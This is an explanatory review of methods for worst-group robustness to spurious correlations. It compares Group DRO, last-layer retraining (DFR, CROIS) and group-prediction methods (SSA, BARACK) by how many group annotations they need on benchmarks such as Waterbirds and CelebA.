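# How few group annotations suffice for worst-group robustness

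## What is worst-group accuracy, and what are group annotations used for?

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group of examples where it performs worst. Researchers report it because average accuracy can hide a consistent failure. A model may learn a cue that goes with the right answer in most of its training data, and then misclassify the few examples where the cue is misleading. The best-established fixes require people to label each example with whether the cue is present. These labels, called group annotations, take time and money to collect, so researchers have done a good deal of work since about 2020 on how few are enough.

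The usual example is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). In the training set, 95 per cent of the waterbirds appear on water and 95 per cent of the landbirds on land. The shape of the bird is a core feature, meaning that it determines the class. The background is a spurious attribute, meaning that it correlates with the class in the training data but does not determine it. A group consists of all examples that share a class and a value of the spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups. The minority groups are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land are the rarest, with 56 of the 4,795 training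 images.

A classifier that used only the backgrounds would get 240 training images wrong and still score 95 per cent, but its accuracy on waterbirds on land would be zero. Real networks rely less completely on backgrounds. After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) reached 97.3 per cent average accuracy on Waterbirds test images and 60.0 per cent on its worst group. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair, the same kind of network scored 94.8 per cent on average and 41.1 per cent on its worst group, which is worse than tossing a coin.

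### The worst-group objective and Group DRO

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the network parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the training data. That average is a weighted sum of the groups' own average losses, in which each group's weight is its share of the data. Waterbirds on land enter the sum with a weight of about 0.012, so getting them right barely lowers it. The worst-group objective ignores the shares and looks only at the group with the highest loss:

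$$R(\theta)=\max_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups, $P_g$ is the distribution of examples within group $g$, $x$ is an input, $y$ is its class and $\ell$ is the loss. Worst-group accuracy, the corresponding measure at test time, is the lowest accuracy within any group.

Sagawa and colleagues minimise this objective with an algorithm called group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which keeps one weight per group. At each step it draws an example, raises the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, rescales all the weights so that they sum to one, and then updates the network in proportion to the group's weight. Groups with high losses therefore dominate training. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example and unusually strong regularisation.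 Without that regularisation, a large network can fit all its training examples, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so every group's training loss is close to zero and reweighting the groups has little effect. On CelebA, Group DRO with ordinary settings had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1 per cent, the same as standard training. With a far stronger penalty on large parameters, Group DRO reached 86.7 per cent, while standard training fell to 37.8.

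In a comparison with tuned settings, Group DRO reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4 per cent on Waterbirds, 88.9 on CelebA and 77.7 on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Standard training reached 63.7, 47.8 and 66.4. Sampling every group equally often, a simpler use of the same annotations, reached 88.0, 83.3 and 64.8. Later papers generally treat Group DRO's result as the full-annotation reference, often called the "oracle", which methods using fewer annotations should approach. They do so because Group DRO uses every available annotation and directly optimises worst-group accuracy.

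Other methods can score higher than the Group DRO reference, because a low worst-group loss on training data does not guarantee a low one on new data. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, discarded training examples until every group was the size of the smallest. This scored 89.1 per cent on Waterbirds against 87.1 for Group DRO, a difference within the noise. On MultiNLI, though, Group DRO scored 78.0, well ahead of the best balancing method at 69.6. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, reported 92.9 per cent on Waterbirds against a published 91.4 for Group DRO. On CelebA, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, reported 89.8 against 88.5, again within the error bars.

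The score of the full-annotation baseline, Group DRO, also varies between papers. On Waterbirds it is 91.4 per cent in Sagawa and colleagues' paper, 89.2 in Nam and colleagues' rerun and 87.1 in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments. A claim to be within two points of full annotation therefore means rather little unless the same team ran both methods.

### The four benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from four datasets. The group sizes below come from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023). Each pair of numbers gives the group's size in the training set, then in the validation set, which researchers hold back for choosing settings.

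| Dataset | Task | Spurious attribute | Smallest group | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird or waterbird | Land or water background | Waterbird on land: 56 / 133 | Landbird on land: 3,498 / 467; landbird on water: 184 / 466; waterbird on water: 1,057 / 133 |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender (male or female) | Blond man: 1,387 / 182 | Blond woman: 22,880 / 2,874; non-blond man: 66,874 / 8,276; non-blond woman: 71,629 / 8,535 |
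| MultiNLI | Whether a second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it (entailment) or does neither (neutral) | Negation word in the second sentence | Entailment with negation: 1,521 / 613 | Entailment without: 67,376 / 26,949; neutral with: 1,992 / 797; neutral without: 66,630 / 26,655; contradiction with: 11,158 / 4,634; contradiction without: 57,498 / 22,814 |
| CivilComments (four groups) | Toxic online comment or not | Mention of a gender, sexual, racial or religious identity | Toxic, no identity: 12,731 / 2,111 | Toxic with identity: 17,784 / 2,944; non-toxic with identity: 90,337 / 14,966; non-toxic, no identity: 148,186 / 25,159 |

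Idrissi and colleagues' table swaps the two class names and the two backgrounds for Waterbirds, so it lists the 56 rare images of waterbirds on land as landbirds on water.

In three of the datasets, the validation set is about as skewed as the training set, but in Waterbirds it is more balanced. It still has more landbirds than waterbirds, but Sagawa and colleagues placed half of each class on land and half on water so that they would have enough rare examples to measure accuracy on them reliably. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2 per cent of the training images and 11 per cent of the validation images. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the backgrounds only because they were generating the images themselves, and they warned that a validation set in practice would probably be skewed too, which would make tuning harder and noisier. This affects every small-budget result on Waterbirds that draws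 its annotations from the validation set, because such a sample contains more than nine times as many of the rarest images as an equally large sample from the training distribution would.

CivilComments figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same groups. The four groups in the table come from pooling eight identities (male, female, LGBT, Black, white, Christian, Muslim and other religion) into a single yes-or-no attribute. The protocol of *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks that includes this dataset, instead pairs each identity separately with each class. This gives 16 groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities. Pooling lets good results on one identity offset bad results on another, so four-group scores tend to be higher. Retraining the last layer scores 70.1 per cent in Kirichenko and colleagues' paper, which uses 16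 groups, and 81.8 per cent in LaBonte and colleagues' paper, which uses four. The two implementations also differ in other ways, but the gap is not evidence of progress. LaBonte and colleagues list Kirichenko and colleagues' paper among those using four groups, although that paper describes 16.

### Four uses of a group annotation

Training the whole network is the most demanding use of group annotations. Group DRO and group balancing both do this, and both need a group annotation for every training example. Group balancing gives each group equal weight by resampling or discarding examples.

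Retraining only the last layer requires far fewer group annotations. The network learns its features by standard training, without group annotations. People then annotate a smaller, separate set of examples, which is used to refit the final linear classifier. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), introduced by Kirichenko and colleagues, is the version in which this set has equal numbers of examples from each group.

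A small annotated set can also be used to predict group labels for the remaining training examples. Nam and colleagues train one model to recognise the spurious attribute, use it to predict the missing labels, and then run Group DRO on the predicted groups. Approximate groups may be good enough. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender attribute in CelebA with a related one, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9 per cent accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, against 86.7 with the correct attribute. But predicted groups can be much less accurate than these. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested group labels from SpRAy, an automatic method that looks for clusters in explanations of a network's decisions, and found that for some minority groups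 as few as 20 per cent were correct. Methods that relied on these labels usually corrected the model less well than they did with true annotations.

The last use of group annotations is tuning. Every method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate or when to stop training, and researchers normally choose them by worst-group accuracy on an annotated validation set. This use is easy to overlook because the annotations never enter the training loss, but when Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

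Methods described as working "without group labels" often still use many group annotations for tuning. Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, trains a first model briefly, treats the examples it misclassifies as likely minority examples, and gives them more weight in a second round of training. Neither round uses group annotations, but they are used to choose how long to train the first model and how much weight to add. LaBonte and colleagues say that one of their own methods also needs no group annotations "other than for model selection". They set aside half of each validation set for this, about 9,900 annotated photographs on CelebA, but report that the method still performs well with 1 per cent of these annotations.

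Recent papers have begun to classify methods by their use of group annotations. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods into group-supervised, validation-group-supervised and unsupervised. The second category includes both Just Train Twice and DFR, so it shows where the annotations come from but not whether they are used to tune the model or to fit it. Kirichenko and colleagues had already argued that this difference matters, and that anyone who has annotated examples for tuning should also use them to fit a better model.

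### What counts as few

Papers state their annotation budgets in at least three ways: as a share of some dataset, as a total, or as the number of examples in the smallest group. These figures can differ widely for the same experiment. In one experiment on Waterbirds, Nam and colleagues annotated 10 per cent of the validation set, which is about 120 images, or 2 per cent of the training and validation images together. They used half of the 120 to train the model that predicts backgrounds, so the paper reports 58 annotated examples, six of which were waterbirds on land. They used the other half, which also had to be annotated, to check that model's predictions.

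These numbers are all correct, but would lead a practitioner to quite different plans. The share does not carry over between datasets, since 5 per cent of the validation set is about 60 images on Waterbirds, 993 on CelebA and 4,123 on MultiNLI. The total does not show how many rare examples it contains. The 993 CelebA photographs, for example, included eight blond men. The count in the smallest group better reflects what a method has to learn from, but leaves out the work of finding those examples. A random 120 images from the Waterbirds training distribution would contain one or two waterbirds on land, not a dozen.

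For someone paying for annotation, the most useful figure is the annotation budget, which is the number of examples whose group a person must record, including those used for tuning and those later discarded. Some methods need a larger budget than they seem to. Idrissi and colleagues, for example, cut every Waterbirds group down to 56 images and trained on only 224, but they needed the group labels of all 4,795 images to choose which ones to keep.

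## How close does retraining the last layer on a few hundred annotated examples come to full annotation?

On the four benchmarks, last-layer retraining comes within about three points of the full-annotation reference, and on two of them it scores slightly higher. On the two image datasets, the new last layer learns from only 500 to 750 examples at a time, but more examples were annotated, up to 27 times as many on CelebA. Last-layer retraining lost a few more points in later experiments with far fewer annotations, and many more in one set of experiments under harder conditions.

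### What standard training has already taught the network

DFR depends on the finding that standard training can learn features that distinguish the classes even when the training images are skewed. Kirichenko and colleagues rebuilt Waterbirds so that they could separate each bird from its background. A ResNet-50 trained on the usual skewed images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8 per cent on ordinary test images and 93.7 per cent on the same birds against plain grey. A network trained on images in which bird and background were unrelated scored 94.7 per cent on the grey images, only one point higher.

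The result held when the training set contained no minority groups, so that every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Worst-group accuracy on ordinary images fell to 38.4 per cent, but on grey images it was still 94 per cent. The result also held when the task was to name the background, which made the bird the spurious attribute. Removing the birds from the images raised accuracy from 77.4 to 93.1 per cent.

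The network's score for each class on a complete image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. In a picture of a waterbird on land, the bird and the background favor different classes, which suggests that the network is wrong when the background has the larger effect. The final layer sets the size of both effects, so it may be possible to correct the errors by retraining only that layer.

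These networks had first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which helps a great deal on a dataset as small as Waterbirds. But Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar in a small network without pretraining, which classified handwritten digits whose colour usually matched their class. When the colour matched in 95 per cent of training images, worst-group accuracy was 40.8 per cent before retraining the last layer and 91.6 after, compared with 94.5 for a network trained without the correlation. When it matched in 99.5 per cent, accuracy rose from 0 to 80.4, so the network had still learned the core feature, but less well.

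### The DFR procedure

DFR has five steps:

1. Train the whole network on the training set by standard training. This takes class labels but no group annotations.
2. Run the held-out examples through the network and save what reaches the final layer. In a ResNet-50 this is a list of 2,048 numbers per image, called its features. Rescale each feature to have mean zero and standard deviation one.
3. Keep every held-out example from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
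4. Discard the old final layer and fit a new one to this balanced subset by logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with fresh random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

With two classes, step 4 looks for the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top\phi(x_i)+b)}\big)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

where $\phi(x_i)$ is the feature list of example $i$, $y_i$ is its class written as $+1$ or $-1$, and $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of this ℓ1 penalty and is the only setting that DFR has to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues tried seven strengths, fitting on half of the held-out set and measuring worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refitted on the whole held-out set with the best value. The same annotations therefore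 served for tuning and for fitting.

The ℓ1 penalty matters because there are more features than examples. The Waterbirds subset has about 500 images, each with 2,048 features, so a linear classifier can usually fit them perfectly in many ways, some of which rely on the background or on noise. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which drops features that add little. Without it, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9 to 87.7 per cent on Waterbirds and from 88.3 to 86.0 per cent on CelebA.

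Averaging fits from different random draws also helps, mostly on CelebA, where one fit scored about 85 per cent and the average of three scored 88.6. Each draw leaves out most examples from the larger groups, and repeated draws bring some of them back.

Retraining more of the network on the same small set did not help. Retraining the last two layers from scratch gave the same result on Waterbirds and a result one point lower on CelebA. Retraining every layer from scratch lowered the Waterbirds result to 35.6 per cent. A few hundred images are enough to fit the roughly two thousand weights in the last layer, but too few to fit the more than twenty million in the whole network.

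### Results on the four benchmarks

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets. The CivilComments figures use the 16 overlapping groups.

| Dataset | Standard training | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 (98.1) | 92.9 (94.2) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| CelebA | 46.9 (95.3) | 88.3 (91.3) | 88.9 (92.9) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 (82.8) | 74.7 (82.1) | 77.7 (81.4) |
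| CivilComments | 55.6 (92.1) | 70.1 (87.2) | 69.9 (88.9) |

The Group DRO column holds published figures, which differ between papers by more than five points on Waterbirds alone. The differences between DFR and Group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments are too small to rank the two methods. On MultiNLI, DFR seems to fall short, since it closes only about three quarters of the gap between standard training and Group DRO. DFR also lowers average accuracy by about four points on the image datasets and five on CivilComments, and Group DRO lowers it by roughly the same amount.

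DFR does not need a particularly good starting network. One Waterbirds network, trained with unusual settings, had a worst-group accuracy of 24.1 per cent, and retraining its last layer raised that to 88.0 per cent.

### Held-out examples and reused ones

Retraining the last layer on examples that the network has already seen would avoid having to set data aside. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this with balanced subsets of the training set, and worst-group accuracy was lower than with held-out data. It was 80.7 per cent against 88.3 on CelebA, 58.0 against 70.1 on CivilComments, and about three points lower on both Waterbirds and MultiNLI. Quantity does not explain the CelebA result, because the balanced training subset has 1,387 photographs per group and the balanced validation subset has only 182.

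A more likely cause is that the network has memorised its rare training examples. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, divided the Waterbirds training set in two and trained a network on the larger part. The network correctly classified all 38 waterbirds on land in that part, but only 44 per cent of the 18 in the held-out part. An example that the network already classifies correctly gives the last layer almost no error to correct. The features of a memorised example may also differ from those of a new image from the same group. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the features and saw such a shift in the minority groups.

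They then removed the minority groups from the network's own training data and used them only to retrain the last layer. This raised the result on CelebA from 80.7 to 89.0 per cent, as the memorisation account predicts, but made almost no difference on Waterbirds (89.9 against 90.2).

LaBonte and colleagues reported in 2023 that retraining the last layer on held-out data could help even when those data were as skewed as the training set, which suggested that fresh data might help in itself. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5 to 100 per cent of the majority groups, separately for the training set and the held-out set, and kept the amount of data fixed. They then compared last-layer retraining with standard training on all the data. Retraining tended to do better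 only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and tended to do worse when it was less balanced.

They had expected a different answer because of neural collapse, an effect in which the features of all training examples in a class shrink towards a single point. Held-out examples would not have collapsed this way, which could have made them more useful. But they found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual length of training, or even after three times as long.

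The two findings are compatible. Hill and colleagues compared skewed held-out data with no retraining at all, while Kirichenko and colleagues compared balanced held-out data with balanced reused data. Taken together, they suggest that most of the improvement comes from balance, and that balance does more when the network has not already memorised the examples. For an annotation budget this means that setting data aside is not a substitute for finding rare examples. (Some of the balance can come from class labels alone.)

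Equal group sizes may not always be best. On MultiNLI, Hill and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy fall as the groups approached equal size, which could partly explain DFR's shortfall there.

### Examples used and examples annotated

DFR's balanced subsets are small because the smallest group limits their size, but Kirichenko and colleagues used the group annotations of the entire validation set to build them.

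| Dataset | Examples in one balanced subset | Annotated for DFR | Annotated for Group DRO, including validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 532 | 1,199 | 5,994 |
| CelebA | 728 | 19,867 | 182,637 |
| MultiNLI | 3,678 | 82,462 | 288,637 |

By this count, DFR saves between 71 and 89 per cent of the annotations. That is a large saving, but much smaller than "a few hundred examples" suggests. CelebA had 27 photographs with group annotations for every photograph in a balanced subset.

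The first column also understates how many examples DFR uses, because each of the ten draws includes different majority examples. On Waterbirds, the ten draws together cover nearly all of the 1,199 images. On CelebA, they cover about 4,900 photographs, although the same 182 blond men appear in every draw.

A team with no group annotations could need fewer than the CelebA row implies. It would already have the class labels, so it could find all 182 blond men in the validation set by annotating only the 3,056 photographs of blond people. Annotating a few hundred of the other photographs would then find enough non-blond men and women for one balanced subset, bringing the total to about 3,500 annotations. The MultiNLI row matters less in practice, since a simple word search can find negations without a human annotator.

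The Waterbirds row is misleading in the other direction, because waterbirds on land are far more common in the validation set than in the training set. At the training set's rate, finding 133 of them by random sampling would take about 11,400 annotations on average, more than twice the number of training images.

Annotating the majority examples that DFR discards seems to add little to worst-group accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues retrained a last layer on 30 per cent of the training set, first on all of that portion and then with every group cut to the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, the cut left 72 images, 18 per group, and worst-group accuracy fell from 88.9 to 87.6 per cent. On CelebA, it rose from 88.9 to 89.7 per cent. These results support their conclusion that the supply of minority examples matters most.

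### CROIS and smaller budgets

Nguyen and colleagues developed a similar method, classifier retraining on independent splits (CROIS), at about the same time as DFR. CROIS trains the network on one part of the data without group annotations, then retrains the last layer on a separate, annotated part. The main difference is that CROIS runs Group DRO on the last layer alone, whereas DFR discards examples to balance the groups.

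This choice matters most for text. On the same MultiNLI features, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.0 per cent, against 64.0 for discarding examples and 67.0 for reweighting them. The version that discarded examples was not full DFR, which scored 74.7. Restricting Group DRO to the last layer made it much less prone to overfitting. With the same annotated 30 per cent of CelebA, it scored 90.4 per cent when training only the last layer and 78.3 when training the whole network.

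In the setting closest to DFR's, CROIS used half of the annotated validation set to retrain the last layer and the other half to choose the final model. It scored 90.9 per cent on Waterbirds, 88.5 on CelebA, 77.4 on MultiNLI and 70.3 on CivilComments. Its MultiNLI score is level with the published Group DRO result, which DFR had fallen short of.

Nguyen and colleagues then cut the annotated validation set to 20, 10 and 5 per cent of its original size. The table shows worst-group accuracy with the standard deviation over three runs.

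| Share of validation annotations | Waterbirds: images annotated | Waterbirds: accuracy | CelebA: images annotated | CelebA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,199 | 90.9 ± 0.1 | 19,867 | 88.5 ± 0.9 |
| 20% | about 240 | 90.4 ± 1.0 | about 3,970 | 89.6 ± 0.4 |
| 10% | about 120 | 88.2 ± 0.9 | about 1,990 | 87.6 ± 0.6 |
| 5% | about 60 | 87.8 ± 1.3 | about 990 | 87.3 ± 1.0 |

This is better evidence about small budgets than the DFR results, because the counts include every annotated example, not just those in a balanced subset. With sixty annotated images, seven of them from the smallest group, worst-group accuracy came within four points of the 91.4 per cent published for Group DRO. On CelebA, with about 990 annotated photographs, roughly nine of them of blond men, it came within two points of Group DRO's 88.9 per cent.

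Sixty images were too few to divide between fitting and checking, so Nguyen and colleagues used all of them to fit the last layer and chose the model by its worst-group accuracy on those same images. They used strong regularisation to prevent overfitting, and searched over its strength, the learning rate and the number of examples per training step. It is not clear how they chose among these settings. Accuracy on the fitted examples would normally favour weak regularisation, yet the setting they report for 5 per cent of Waterbirds is the strongest they tried. If they used other annotated data to choose, the true budget was larger than 60 images.

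The favourable validation set also raises the scores in the Waterbirds column. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues drew the annotated examples from the training set instead. With 10 per cent of it, about 480 images that would include five or six waterbirds on land, CROIS scored 83.5 per cent with default settings and 86.4 with the best regularisation they tried. The smallest validation sample had an eighth as many images and gave a slightly better result. With 30 per cent of the training set, the score was 89.6. They left out 5 per cent because they could not draw a single waterbird on land for the retraining. All of these runs also used the full annotated validation set to choose the model, so the 10 per cent run used about 1,700 annotated images in total.

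*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) put DFR through a harsher test, on eight image datasets of 1,000 examples each in which the rarest group made up 1 per cent of the data. The balanced sets for retraining had eight examples per group, or 32 in total. Worst-group accuracy changed by three points or less on four of the datasets and rose by 14 to 38 points on the other four. Even after the larger gains, it never exceeded 61 per cent. Group DRO, which used every annotation, did better than DFR on seven of the eight datasets.

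CROIS also had about eight rare examples per group in its smallest Waterbirds sample, so the number alone cannot explain such different results. The 2026 experiments lacked most of what had helped in the earlier ones. The networks started from random weights and learned from only 800 images. The 32 examples came from the network's own training set, which it had already learned to classify perfectly on most of the datasets. There was no penalty on the weights, and the validation set used to decide when to stop had just two examples from each minority group. The experiments reused training data so that every method would start from the same network and the same data, which the paper acknowledges probably made DFR less effective.

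On a ninth dataset, of microscope images of ovarian follicles, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1 to 70.8 per cent, ahead of Group DRO at 66.7. The smallest group had 93 training examples and the balanced set had 372. The larger balanced set probably helped, but this network had also not memorised its training images. The test set has only about 150 images, so a handful of them could account for the lead over Group DRO.

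## How many annotations are needed if a model predicts the groups of the remaining data?

Predicting the missing groups takes about as many annotations as retraining the last layer. In experiments from 2022, about 60 annotated images on Waterbirds and 993 on CelebA were enough to come within roughly two points of the results with full annotation.

A model trained on the annotated examples predicts the groups of the remaining training data, and Group DRO then uses these predictions to train a new network. The annotations can influence every layer of this network, unlike in DFR, which leaves the features unchanged.

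### Learning to recognise groups from a few examples

Nam and colleagues call their version Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA). The class of every training example is already known, so their predictor only has to recognise the spurious attribute, such as whether the background is land or water. They train it on half of the annotated examples and use the other half to choose its settings.

A few dozen images are very little data for training a large network, so SSA also uses the training images that have no group annotation. When the predictor is at least 95 per cent confident about one of these images, SSA treats the prediction as a correct label and trains on it. This is a standard technique in semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled data.

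A single confidence threshold makes the predictor drift towards the majority. The predictor is trained on more majority examples, so it becomes confident about them sooner. Those examples then dominate its further training, which makes it still more likely to predict the majority. In one CelebA experiment, the predictor was first trained on 494 annotated photographs, four of them of blond men. With one threshold for all groups, it then trained on about 105,000 of its own predictions. Blond men made up 0.68 per cent of these predictions but 0.83 per cent of the photographs.

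SSA therefore gives each group its own threshold. The group with the fewest annotated examples keeps the threshold of 95 per cent. For every other group $g$, SSA picks the lowest threshold $\tau_g$ that satisfies

$$|L_g|+|U_g(\tau_g)|\;\le\;|L_{\min}|+|U_{\min}(0.95)|$$

Here $L_g$ is the set of annotated examples from group $g$ that the predictor trains on, and $U_g(\tau)$ is the set of unannotated examples that the predictor places in group $g$ with confidence of at least $\tau$. The subscript "min" marks the group with the fewest annotated examples. Under this rule, no group supplies more training examples than the rarest one. In the CelebA experiment, the rule left between 501 and 716 photographs per group, and the share of blond men rose to 29.5 per cent.

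The table shows the percentage of blond men that the predictor recognised as men when 10 or 5 per cent of the CelebA validation set had group annotations.

| What the predictor trained on | 10% annotated | 5% annotated |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated photographs only | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| Also its own confident predictions, one threshold | 76.4 | 67.8 |
| Also its own confident predictions, a threshold per group | 83.6 | 75.7 |

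At the smaller budget, using the single threshold was slightly worse than ignoring the unannotated photographs. Separate thresholds helped at both budgets but lowered accuracy on the larger groups. With 5 per cent annotated, accuracy on non-blond women fell from 92.2 to 83.3 per cent.

SSA also divides the training set into three parts and labels each part with a predictor trained on the other two, because a predictor trained on its own guess about an image tends to repeat that guess. Without this step, accuracy on blond men fell by seven points at the larger budget and four at the smaller one.

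### Accuracy as the budget shrinks

Nam and colleagues ran the whole procedure with 100, 20, 10 and 5 per cent of each validation set. The table shows the worst-group accuracy in per cent. The last row shows the result of their own run of Group DRO with every training and validation example annotated.

| Share of validation annotations | Waterbirds: images annotated | Waterbirds: accuracy | CelebA: images annotated | CelebA: accuracy |
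|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,199 | 89.0 | 19,867 | 89.8 |
| 20% | about 240 | 88.9 | about 3,970 | 88.9 |
| 10% | about 120 | 88.9 | about 1,990 | 90.0 |
| 5% | about 60 | 87.1 | 993 | 86.7 |
| Full annotation (Group DRO) | 5,994 | 89.2 | 182,637 | 88.5 |

Accuracy barely changes until the last step, where it drops by two points on Waterbirds and three on CelebA. It does not drop similarly on the two text datasets. On MultiNLI, 4,123 annotated sentence pairs gave 76.5 per cent, compared with 76.6 for both the whole validation set and full annotation, though results varied more between runs at the smaller budget. On CivilComments, 5 per cent of the annotations gave 69.5 per cent, compared with 69.9 for the whole validation set. Just Train Twice, which uses the annotations only for tuning, fell to 76.0 per cent on Waterbirds at the smallest budget.

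The 5 per cent results depend on very few rare examples. The CelebA sample contained eight blond men. The predictor trained on four and was tested on the other four, so its measured accuracy on blond men could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. With so few examples, a different random sample could easily give a different result.

The true budget is also somewhat larger than the table shows, because Nam and colleagues took the learning rate and the penalty on large weights for the Group DRO stage from Just Train Twice, which used the whole annotated validation set for tuning.

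### Fixing the number of examples per group

Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) tested the same two-stage idea in *BARACK*, but annotated an equal number of examples from every group. This shows more directly how many rare examples a predictor needs, though it leaves out the effort of finding, say, 64 examples of a rare group.

BARACK's predictor gives each group a probability and uses the known class to rule groups out. If an image has the class label "waterbird", the predictor sets the probability of both landbird groups to zero and only has to distinguish waterbirds on land from waterbirds on water. When Sohoni and colleagues withheld the class from the predictor, the final worst-group accuracy fell on all four of their datasets, often by ten points or more.

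Two of those datasets, U-MNIST and U-CIFAR10, define groups differently from the other work discussed so far. The task in U-MNIST is to classify whether a handwritten digit is below five, and the task in U-CIFAR10 is to distinguish animals from vehicles. The groups are the ten original classes of each dataset, and one class (the digit 8 in U-MNIST, aeroplanes in U-CIFAR10) has only 5 per cent of its usual training examples. Neither dataset has an obvious spurious attribute.

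The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. "8 + 8" means eight annotated examples per group for training and another eight for validation, for a total of 64 images on Waterbirds or CelebA and 160 on the datasets with ten groups.

| Annotated per group | Waterbirds | CelebA | U-MNIST | U-CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 60.6 | 39.7 | 93.4 | 88.4 |
| 8 + 8 | 83.0 | 81.1 | 96.2 | 90.4 |
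| 16 + 16 | 86.9 | 83.0 | 96.4 | 90.5 |
| 32 + 32 | 89.6 | 83.8 | 96.9 | 94.5 |
| 64 + 64 | – | 84.3 | 97.4 | 95.2 |
| Full annotation (Group DRO) | 90.9 | 89.3 | 98.6 | 97.0 |

(Waterbirds has no last entry because its training set contains only 56 waterbirds on land.)

With 256 annotated images, BARACK came within 1.3 points of full annotation on Waterbirds. On CelebA it fell 5.5 points short with the same number, and doubling the number of annotated images gained only half a point.

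Results also varied more with small budgets. Sohoni and colleagues drew a new set of annotated examples for each of ten runs. On Waterbirds, the standard deviation between runs was 5.9 points with eight examples per group and 0.9 with 32. A team that annotates only one set of 64 images could therefore do much better or worse than the average of 83.0 per cent.

To see what the predicted labels added, Sohoni and colleagues also ran Group DRO on the annotated training images alone. With eight images per group, this scored 76.4 per cent on Waterbirds and 56.9 on CelebA, well below BARACK's 83.0 and 81.1. The unannotated data helped less with 32 per group, where the gap narrowed to about three points on Waterbirds and seven on CelebA.

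The basic version of BARACK trains its predictor only on annotated examples. On U-CIFAR10, Sohoni and colleagues tried a semi-supervised predictor, which also learned from the unannotated images. With eight annotated examples per group, the predictor's accuracy on the group it predicted worst rose from 42.9 to 83.7 per cent, and the final model's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.4 to 94.0 per cent. The basic version needed four times as many annotations to reach a similar final accuracy.

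On CelebA, SSA scored 86.7 per cent with only eight annotated blond men, while basic BARACK scored 84.3 per cent with 128. This may be partly because SSA's predictor also learned from unannotated photographs. But the two teams tuned their methods differently, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

### Why imperfect predictions can be good enough

At its smallest budget, SSA's predictor correctly classified about 75.7 per cent of blond men and 92.7 per cent of blond women, yet the final model performed almost as well as one trained with full annotation. A rough calculation shows how this is possible. At those rates, the group predicted to be blond men in the training set would contain about 1,050 men and 1,670 women. Most of the group would be misclassified, but men would make up 39 per cent of it, compared with 6 per cent of all blond people in the training set.

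Suppose that Group DRO gave the four predicted groups equal weight. Blond men would then carry about 10 per cent of the total weight, up from 0.85 per cent in standard training. More generally, if a share $p$ of a predicted minority group really belongs there and the rest comes from the majority group of the same class, its average loss is

$$L_{\text{predicted}}=p\,L_{\text{minority}}+(1-p)\,L_{\text{majority}}$$

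provided that the predictor's errors have nothing to do with how hard each example is to classify. A model that does badly on the true minority will then also have a high loss on the predicted one, and Group DRO will act on it. The condition matters. If the predictor missed exactly those blond men whose hair colour was hard to recognise, they would end up among the many blond women, where their high losses would hardly affect the average.

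Sohoni and colleagues tested whether real prediction errors are harmless in this way. They randomly flipped true group labels until each group was mislabeled as each other group exactly as often as in BARACK's predictions, then ran Group DRO on the flipped labels. In most settings the results were close to BARACK's, so its errors did about as little damage as random ones. On U-MNIST with few annotations, BARACK did worse than random flipping, although the gap shrank with more annotations.

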